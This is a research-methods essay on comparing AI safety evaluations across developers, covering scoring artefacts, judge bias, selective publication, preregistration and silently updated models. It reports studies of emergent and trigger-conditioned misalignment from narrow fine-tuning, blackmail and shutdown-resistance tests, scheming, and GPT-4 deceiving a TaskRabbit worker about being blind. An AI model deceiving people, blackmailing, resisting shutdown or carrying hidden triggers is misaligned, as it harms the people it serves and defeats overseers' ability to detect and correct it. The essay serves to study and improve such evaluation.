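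Gringras attributes the errors to long answers, in which a model's reasoning about a request can look like partial compliance with it. This can distort comparisons between developers because some companies' models write much more than others. Llama 4 often reasoned at length before choosing an option, while the other models mostly just gave a letter. Scoring the first option letter in each answer gave Llama 4 a score of 76.7% on BBQ in one condition. Scoring the last one raised this to 93.0% and barely changed the other models' scores. A study using the first method would have reported a weakness in Meta's model that came from its writing style.

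Another error arose when Gringras tested some commercial agent software. The scoring code counted the pronoun "I" as answer option I, which helped create a 48-point gap between two products on a test of factual recall. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Rerunning the analysis with different statistical choices had not revealed the error, but reading the raw answers next to their scores did. Before comparing companies, researchers should check every model's raw answers against their scores, and look especially closely at any model with an unusual score.

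### Opposite effects behind an average

Map-reduce affected sycophancy differently across the five models with sycophancy results. On the same questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4, while the other three models changed by between −4.2 and +3.3 points. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average rose by only 0.4 points. A reader who saw only that average would probably conclude that map-reduce doesn't affect sycophancy.

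The sub-questions may help explain this. About half of the ones Opus 4.6 wrote mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and it gave a non-sycophantic answer in only 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 mentioned such details about half as often. However, a model may have mentioned the user's opinions on the same questions where it was already most likely to agree with the user. Gringras could test the explanation by removing these details from a random half of the sub-questions.

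Researchers should report the effect on each model separately, as with the filler in UK AISI's study. The average would be a poor guide for a company using Opus 4.6 with map-reduce, and it would hide a large improvement from one using Llama 4.

### Showing that two results are alike

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that there is no difference and check whether the data contradict that assumption. A small study often misses even a large difference. Suppose that one company's model blackmails in 10 of 100 runs and another's in 14 of 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The second model could easily blackmail twice as often as the first.

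In *equivalence testing*, researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Unlike in an ordinary significance test, they start by assuming that the true difference is at least that large, and they call two results equivalent only if the data rule this out. They run one test against each end of the margin, with a 5% risk of error in each, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Gringras set the margin in advance at 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

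Two results from the study show how equivalence differs from non-significance. ReAct lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to −0.3. The interval excludes zero, so the drop is statistically significant, but it also lies within the 2-point margin, so ReAct is equivalent to direct questioning by that standard. For ten questions about AI itself, which served as a control in the format comparison, the difference between formats was 1 point and not significant. Its 95% interval ran from −16 to +15 points, so the data were compatible with no effect or a very large one.

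Averaging can hide opposite effects in an equivalence test too. Overall, the critic scaffold was equivalent to direct questioning, lowering the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, but it lowered the share by 7.6 points on BBQ and raised it by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA. When each scaffold was compared with direct questioning on one benchmark at a time, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence.

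Gringras compared scaffolds, but researchers can compare developers in the same way. In its 2025 scheming tests, OpenAI found almost no difference between its models and Anthropic's. To claim that the models behave alike, OpenAI would have needed to state a margin and show that the interval around the difference fell inside it. The right margin depends on how common the failure is. A margin of two percentage points may be reasonable when models fail a quarter of the time, but it would treat failure rates of 0.1% and 1.9% as equivalent even though the second is 19 times the first. For rare and serious failures, researchers should set the margin as a ratio.

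### Whether one score can rank the models

Regulators and customers would like a single safety score for each model. Such a score is useful for ranking only if the models would keep roughly the same order on other tests. Gringras estimated this with a *generalizability coefficient*, which is the variance between models divided by that variance plus the error that comes from the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks. For four of each, counting direct questioning as one of the scaffolds, the standard formula is

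G = V(model) / ( V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(rest)/16 )

*V(model)* measures how much the models differ in their average safety across all scaffolds and benchmarks of the kinds studied. *V(model × scaffold)* measures how much their relative positions change from one scaffold to another, and *V(model × benchmark)* does the same for benchmarks. *V(rest)* covers chance and changes specific to one combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The last three terms are sources of error that averaging reduces, so the formula divides them by the number of scaffolds, benchmarks or combinations. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model adds no error, because it doesn't change how they compare.

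The coefficient can range from 0 to 1, and Gringras obtained 0.251. If someone repeated the study with four other benchmarks and four other scaffolds of the same kinds, the models' new average scores should correlate with the old ones at only about 0.25. The published variance implies that the models' underlying averages typically differ from the overall mean by about 2.6 points, and that the choice of tests adds an error of about 4.5 points. Most of that error arises because different models do well on different benchmarks.

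The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so a single score could be worthless for ranking these models or quite reliable. The interval is this wide largely because the calculation uses only five models, since Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results. The estimate itself rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0 if the excluded answers are put back. It therefore doesn't support ranking companies by one overall safety score, but it doesn't prove that such a ranking is impossible.

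Models can differ in safety even when the coefficient is low. On direct sycophancy questions alone, their scores ranged from 11% to 49%. It is also unsurprising that the models rank differently on stereotyping, flattery, false beliefs and refusals. For a study of one failure, such as blackmail, researchers should calculate the coefficient across many scenarios that test for it. A low result would then be more worrying, because it would suggest that the scenarios don't measure a single tendency.

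### Whether the test treated every model equally

The token limit mattered here, as it did in the labelling experiment of summer 2026. Gringras had planned to allow 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for scaffolded ones, but a configuration error applied the lower limit to both. Among the XSTest and OR-Bench answers with detailed logs, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's final responses reached at least 1,000 tokens, compared with under 2% of GPT-5.2's. The limit probably cut off many more of Gemini's answers than GPT-5.2's, and a judge can't assess a refusal or a harmful instruction that would have come after the cutoff.

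Unreadable answers raise a similar problem. With ReAct, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points when they were left out. A cross-developer study should report both figures, along with each model's share of unreadable answers.

One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, built much of the software that ran the tests. Gringras acknowledged this conflict and repeated the main analysis without Opus 4.6. The loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. Opus 4.6's own scores therefore did not create the main result. The prompts and the rules for reading answers may still have suited Opus 4.6 better than the other models. Testing for that would require a second version of the software,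 built without Anthropic's models.

Gringras preregistered the main scaffold comparison and published a list of later changes, including adding Mistral's model, replacing the planned statistical model and trying far fewer alternative analyses than promised. These changes are unlikely to explain the large loss under map-reduce, which appeared in all 18 versions of the main analysis. But the format comparison was exploratory. Gringras designed it after the scaffold results had pointed to missing options, so its estimates need a new test with more questions.

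The benchmarks are also much simpler than agentic tasks. Each question requires one answer, and none gives the model a goal to protect over many steps. The study is good evidence that format and scoring can distort a comparison between developers, but it doesn't show how large the distortion would be in a test for blackmail or sabotage.

### Choosing and checking the judge

The first precaution is to hide which model produced each transcript. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas that models had picked from a shared list. The models rated a set about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own choice than when it was labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true.

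Hiding models' names does not prevent self-favouritism when judges read the models' own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question with the names hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three positions. Revealing the names reduced the average bias by 0.09 positions. The judges were probably responding to style or to shared ideas about what makes a good answer. That would also fit the results of Chae and colleagues, whose judges rated selections from a fixed list, which carried no writing style. They found no overall favouritism without labels after adjusting for the quality of the selections and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

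To measure favouritism, researchers should compare how different judges score the same answers. Comparing the scores that one judge gives to different models is misleading, because a judge from the company with the best model will seem biased even if it is fair. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that the one-judge measure had a correlation of 0.95 with model quality. With the better measure, judges from four model families gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than other judges did.

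In *Re-Search* (2026), each judge rated its own model family higher, but leaving out those ratings did not change the order of the models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A cross-developer study should therefore use judges from at least two companies, report each judge's results separately and check whether any conclusion depends on a judge scoring its own company's model.

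Most of this evidence concerns the quality of answers, but safety judges also have to detect failures, and weaker judges miss many. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, compared small judges with a GPT-5 judge on safety conversations in Norwegian. The smallest judge gave a pass or a low severity rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as severe, while two larger ones did so about 10% of the time. Because a strict judge lowers every model's score, Gautam and colleagues recommend publishing both the scores and the differences between models, but basing claims about deployment on the differences. Relying on the differences works only if the judge makes similar errors on every model. Even then, a judge that misses 44% of failures and raises no false alarms would shrink a true 40-point gap to about 22 points.

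Human labels can reveal errors that differ between companies. Suppose that two models each fail in 30% of 1,000 runs, and that a judge catches 95% of one model's failures but only 70% of the other's. It will report 28.5% and 21%, a gap that doesn't exist. To correct the second figure, people could read 100 of that model's flagged transcripts and 200 of those that passed. If they confirm all 100 and find 23 missed failures among the 200, the estimated failure rate is

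0.21 × 100/100 + 0.79 × 23/200 ≈ 0.30

Reading only the flagged transcripts would have revealed none of the missed failures. Readers must also be given a separate random sample of transcripts from each model, and they should not know which company's model produced them. After removing names and other obvious clues, researchers can ask readers and judges to guess the developer. If they guess much better than chance, the transcripts still contain clues to the developer's identity.

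Gringras checked the scoring with other language models but not with blinded human ratings of the open answers. On about 50 of the XSTest and OR-Bench answers, GPT-5.2's verdicts agreed only moderately with the original ones (kappa 0.49). On a much larger sample, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed more closely (kappa 0.86), so a judge's apparent reliability can depend heavily on which second judge checks it and on which answers. Human judges can also disagree: two trained researchers in a study by Awuni and colleagues agreed on only 66.5% of pairs when choosing the better of two answers or calling a tie. At least two people should therefore label each transcript independently, and researchers should publish how often the labelers disagreed.

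## Selective publication: emergent misalignment and later tests on more models

Researchers can score every transcript correctly and still mislead readers by publishing only the model, prompt or measure that gave a striking result. Readers can't see what a team tried and dropped, but other teams can test the result by repeating the experiment on more models. Several teams have done this for *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, and their results differ.

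### The original finding and its eight questions

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* in early 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (gave the finished model a short extra round of training) on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, while a copy trained on secure code did not.

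"Emergent Misalignment" also reports repeating the experiment on other OpenAI models and on open models from Alibaba and Mistral. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and almost absent in GPT-4o mini, so the first paper already gave a reason to doubt that every model was susceptible.

The best-known figure, that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, comes from eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose these questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered, the rate was 6%. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), those 48 cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical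 advice. Betley and colleagues published both figures, but many later studies used only the eight questions.

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training of GPT-4o on insecure code, 7.5% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. The effect is therefore real in GPT-4o, but smaller than the widely cited figure. It also varied greatly between questions. On a 100-point alignment scale, the two copies differed by 32 points when asked for a wish and by 2 when a user complained about her husband. The average gap was about 12 points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48 questions.

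The fall from 20% to 7.5% may have little to do with the model. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same set of answers from emergent misalignment experiments in several ways, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and whether borderline scores counted. It also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of that model's coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% is therefore hard to interpret without a control like the secure-code copy.

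### Twelve more models

Schreiber and Goldstein later tested 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power-seeking. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They trained each model on insecure code and separately on secure code, and counted the effect as present if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one. They ran the experiment twice with different random *seeds*, the numbers that set the chance elements of training, but data from the second run are missing for one model.

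The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored in each run, for six of the models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
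| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | Neither |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs. Three showed it in one run, six showed it in neither, and the model with missing data did not show it in its first run. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is far from universal, which seems right for training on insecure code.

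However, "2 of 12" is a harsh count because it requires a positive result in both runs. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both runs will detect it only 64% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B just missed the 0.05 cut-off in its first run, with a p-value of 0.051. Five models had at least one positive run, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the extra three, since six of the seven positive runs stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. Doing only one run per model would have been even worse, because the results for three models would have depended on which run the researchers did.

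The effect also seemed to grow with model size, and both models that showed it consistently had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) gives some support to this. Costa and Vicente trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters on the same kinds of code. All four scored 21 to 52 points lower on a 100-point scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. But the study used the original eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had picked based on their results on GPT-4o.

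The newest comparison found no clear relation with model size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.565, Llama 3.3 70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8 27B 0.001. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't check the pattern above 200 billion. They also trained each model only once per dataset, which looks risky given the table above.

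Results for Llama 3.3 70B varied widely with the training data. The insecure-code experiment found no consistent effect on it, but it was the second most susceptible model when Domingues and colleagues averaged over 13 datasets. Bad advice seems to cause emergent misalignment more readily than bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had a stronger effect on GPT-4o than insecure code did. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them got significantly worse, though some of the test sentences were about human safety, which is close to what the training taught.

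A developer who reads only that insecure code affected 2 of 12 models could therefore underestimate the risk from other narrow training. The general claim that narrow harmful training can cause broader misalignment has held up better across models than the well-known insecure-code experiment.

### When a clean result is a false negative

A failed replication can also be a false negative, because questions chosen to show the effect in GPT-4o can miss it in models where it takes another form. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the eight models trained on insecure code averaged no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, yet they had become noticeably more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18.

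*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling way that tests can miss misalignment. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rates were 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

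The trigger doesn't have to involve code. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. It then misbehaved 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

This also affects a control in the original paper. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes, and it did not seem misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data becomes misaligned when the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

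These experiments used models already known to be affected by training on pure insecure code, so they don't prove that the seven clean models in the 12-model study have the same hidden fault. But they do show that a clean score on standard questions is weak evidence that a model is unaffected. A replication should therefore include at least one prompt that resembles the training data.

A study that uses a system prompt to look for hidden misalignment should also run that prompt on the control. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code early, before it seemed misaligned, and then gave it system prompts about code. Between 36% and 45% of its answers were misaligned, but so were 60% to 64% of the answers from a copy trained on secure code, so the result is weak evidence that the insecure code caused a hidden fault. A hidden fault is more plausible in Qwen3-235B,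 where hostile prompts and a prompt about insecure code produced misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time in the early-stopped copy and 21% to 27% of the time in the secure one.

### How selection works at each stage

Selection begins with the choice of model, because researchers can only test models they have access to. Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune only one closed model, GPT-4o, because they found no fine-tuning service for Anthropic's or Google's leading models. A team that finds no failure in the first model it tests may drop the idea, even if another company's model would have failed.

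Teams next select prompts by revising them until they see an effect. This biases results towards the model used for tuning them, as Anthropic's summer 2026 study illustrates, and risks the circular analysis that UK AISI tried to avoid. Then somebody decides whether to write up the result. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) lists reasons why negative results rarely appear: reviewers reject them, they take time to write, and few people cite them. After publication, readers select again by repeating the most quotable number.

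An invented example shows what this does to the published record. Researchers suspect 200 different failures and try each in one model. Of these, 20 are general, meaning that most companies' models have them. Another 60 exist only in the model tested, and 120 don't exist at all. A test detects a real failure 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If researchers publish every positive result and nothing else, the published failures will be

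20 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.8 + 120 × 0.05 = 16 + 48 + 6 = 70

Only 16 of the 70 reports, or about 23%, describe general failures. Nearly all of the reports are true of the model tested, but most would be wrong if applied to the industry as a whole. More runs on that model wouldn't help, because the main problem is the 48 genuine failures that no other model shares.

Now suppose the researchers try up to ten prompts per suspicion and publish if any of them works. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so false reports rise from 6 to 48. The researchers also catch almost every real failure. They now publish 128 reports, of which only 16% are of general failures and 38% are false. To keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%, they would need a limit of about 0.5% for each prompt, which would make real failures harder to detect.

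Testing on a second company's model helps a great deal, but only if the researchers can't keep trying prompts on it. The table applies such a test to the 70 reports from the one-prompt case, with the same error rates.

| | General | Only in first model | Not real | Total | Share general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported from first model | 16 | 48 | 6 | 70 | 23% |
| Confirmed in second, one fixed prompt | 12.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 | 83% |
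| Confirmed in second, up to ten prompts | 16.0 | 19.3 | 2.4 | 37.7 | 42% |

With one fixed prompt, a confirmed failure is probably general, but the researchers would miss about three of the 16 general failures, so a single failed replication isn't conclusive. They would miss almost none with ten prompts, but more than half of their apparent replications would be false.

The 23% depends on the assumed proportions, and the real ones are unknown. If 60 of the suspected failures were general and 20 were confined to one model, the share would be about 69%. The example can't be used to estimate how many published AI failures are general, but it shows why a well-run study of one model doesn't establish whether a failure is general.

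### Three model families and 2,430 ways to test them

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how far such choices can move a result. She tested *anchoring*, the human tendency to let a number one has just seen pull one's own estimate towards it. The experiment combined:

- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer
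- three ways of mentioning the anchor
- five questions
- two rules for handling outliers

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of one experiment, each of which a researcher could defend. Vaccaro plotted all the results side by side in a *specification curve* to show their full range. On the index she used, 0 means no anchoring, and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

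Among 2,430 noisy measurements, a few will be extreme even if the underlying effect is steady, so the share of versions near each value matters more than the two ends of the range. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

Her most useful point for cross-developer studies is that a researcher who reports a consistent finding across three models from different families could have picked those models, and the settings, because the results agreed. The consistency may therefore not be the check on the result that it sounds like. Almost any cross-developer study could include such a claim.

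A rough calculation shows how easily selective reporting can make an effect look consistent. Vaccaro's design has 270 settings, not counting the choice of model. Suppose each model shows human-like anchoring in its own random 20% of them. Three models named in advance would all show it in 0.8% of settings, or about two of the 270. If the researcher could instead pick the best of three models in each family, the chance of finding one that shows anchoring in a given setting would be 49% per family and about 12% for all three families together. The researcher could then report a consistent effect across three families in some 31 settings, even though the results are random. Real models are more alike than this, but readers of the finished paper couldn't tell whether the effect was consistent or the result of selection.

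### Naming the models in advance

Researchers can prevent selective reporting by naming every model before collecting data and then reporting the results for all of them. Vaccaro says that a study that commits to three models and reports all three provides far stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that showed the effect. In her preregistration template, researchers also list the exact model versions, the full prompts, the judge's version and instructions, and the rule for handling refusals. They have to state how many prompts they piloted, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. They may adapt the design during the study if they write down the rules for doing so beforehand.

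Researchers should choose the models for a study across developers by a rule, such as taking the newest general-purpose model that each company sells on a given date. Their plan should also cover what they will do if a company withdraws a model or blocks the test. Otherwise they can omit a model with inconvenient results for a reason that sounds technical.

Evidence from psychology suggests that selective publication matters. When psychologists repeated 100 published studies, 36% of the replications gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals, and the effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This difference would be expected if preregistration reduced selection, though some of it may arise because researchers preregister different kinds of questions.

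Vaccaro answers several objections, including one from Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because the expense of recruiting people used to limit how many versions of an experiment anyone could try. This seems clearly right, since the ten-prompt example above would be expensive to run with human volunteers but takes an afternoon with an API.

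Another objection is that researchers can explore first and then preregister whatever worked. Vaccaro relies on researchers to disclose their pilot tests, and concedes that dishonest people can lie. AI researchers have a better safeguard that most fields lack. They can register their prompts and prediction before a new model comes out, when they can't have tried them on that model.

Others prefer to publish code so that anyone can rerun the experiment. Outsiders can then check the final version, but they can't see the versions that came before it. Another concern is that a single registered design is only one arbitrary choice among thousands. To address this, Vaccaro proposes registering the whole range of prompts and settings, with a rule for combining the results, much as UK AISI drew its settings at random.

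Researchers who preregister a study can still explore, as long as they label the exploration and confirm any surprising result in a separate study. This addresses the objection that strict plans would stop researchers from noticing surprises, which is strongest in safety work because many important failures there were surprises. Betley and colleagues roughly followed this practice within one paper, and readers can discount the 20% because the paper also reports the 6%.

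### Anecdotes, missing controls and early alarms

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and 11 colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader complaint, comparing research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had counted how often she produced meaningless combinations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

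Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI research relies on anecdotes in the same way. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also find that many studies lack a proper control. For shutdown tests like those Google DeepMind re-examined, they suggest posing the same conflict between instructions in a harmless story, in which the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Without such a control, a cross-developer study could find "shutdown resistance" in every company's models when it had measured only how they handle conflicting instructions.

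The critique is strongest against claims about how common scheming is or why it happens, and weaker against claims that it happens at all, since one genuine transcript can be enough to support those. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a single event may be a fluke, as when a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out once. That is a good reason to repeat the run and read the transcript closely, but researchers don't need to test 20 models before reporting the result. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early release is sometimes justified, because models change every few months and a full set of controls could delay a study until it no longer matters. They also single out the emergent misalignment paper for praise because it carefully tested when the behaviour spread and when it did not.

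The argument for raising alarms early is that if a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm, waiting for firm proof is a mistake. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They respond by separating what people do from what they claim. A single observation that a model did something can justify monitoring, follow-up tests and incident reports, but not the claim that models in general do it or that the researchers know why.

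Early publication worked fairly well for emergent misalignment. Within about 15 months, other teams had found which models were most affected, shown that stopping training earlier often avoided the problem, and discovered that some apparent cures only hid it. They also corrected each other's work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) revised their own finding. About 40 examples of good financial advice had seemed to cure a misaligned model so thoroughly that further bad training had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

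An early report of a failure does little harm if the researchers list the models and prompts they tried, including those that showed nothing, and if someone then checks the result on other models. The check can be cheap for failures that need only prompting. The 22-model blackmail rerun cost about $440, so following up all 70 reports in the invented example at that price would cost about $31,000. Someone would still have to publish the 50 or so failed replications.

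## Models that change behind the same name: the ChatGPT study and later API audits

A model's name often no longer refers to the model used in a published test, though anyone repeating the test has to assume it does. Companies revise models without renaming them, outside hosts run compressed copies, and requests sometimes reach the wrong server. A failed replication may therefore reflect a change in the model, and an apparent difference between two companies' models may exist only because they were tested on different dates.

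### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one, the models had to think step by step and then say whether a number was prime. The final version of the paper used 500 prime and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

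The first version, which got most of the attention, used only the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy on those fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, a drop reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the correct answer was always yes, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that could identify primes from one that always said yes. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. Even when a model listed all the divisors it needed to check, it usually skipped the divisions.

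The balanced test supports most of this. The June version called about 99% of the 1,000 numbers composite, so its score of 51.1% is close to the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer. The March version's 84.0% is harder to explain this way, because it got nearly all the primes and about 70% of the composites right. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even. A model that recognised even numbers and called everything else prime would have scored about 78%. That shortcut would not have worked on Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because they had removed every number with a factor below 30.

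The March version also wrote out its steps, averaging 638 characters per answer, while the June version averaged about four. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from the June version ignoring the instruction to write out its steps, which is a change in behaviour and poor evidence of lost ability. This is less reassuring for safety researchers, who usually measure behaviour.

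To test safety, Chen and colleagues also asked the models 100 sensitive questions, such as how to make money illegally. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4 answered far more often than GPT-3.5 in March, but by June the difference was small, in the other direction and well within chance. Such a test also needs questions that the model should answer, a kind of balance that the first prime test lacked. If every question should be refused, an update that makes the model refuse everything will look like an improvement in safety.

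### Four kinds of change

Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so anyone could see that the model had changed, but other changes are harder to notice.

A company may announce a new release and serve it under an existing name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Gringras used that name to test DeepSeek V3.2, and "mistral-large-latest" to test Mistral Large 2. Someone who reruns that study's code later may well be testing different models.

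A company can also change a model, or the instructions around it, without telling anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. New weights or a new system prompt could cause that. In 2025, altered system prompts changed the chatbot Grok on the social network X three times. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues attribute those changes to rogue employees or bad updates in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

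The same model can behave differently on different hosts, even with identical original weights. Many hosts use *quantization*, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which slightly changes the model's probabilities. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while another host, Groq, didn't disclose its precision. Microsoft's Azure also filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so a harmful request could fail on Azure but succeed on OpenAI's API even when both run the same model.

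Finally, faults in the serving system can change a model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's, so two teams testing Sonnet 4 on the same day through different services could have faced very different risks. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so an agent that started a run on a wrong one could have stayed on it for many steps. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

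Asking for a dated snapshot protects against announced releases, but less so against new filters, hidden instructions, compression or misrouting. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine developers. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only Anthropic named the exact snapshot behind its safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without linking them to a dated API name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. The review covers only what the companies make public, and one person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

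### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Outsiders can still compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers came from the same model. The researcher sends the same prompts to a trusted copy, A, and to the API under suspicion, B, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The test then counts how many positions in two answers to the same prompt contain the same token or character. If *K* is the average count, the distance between A and B is

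K(A,A) + K(B,B) − 2 × K(A,B)

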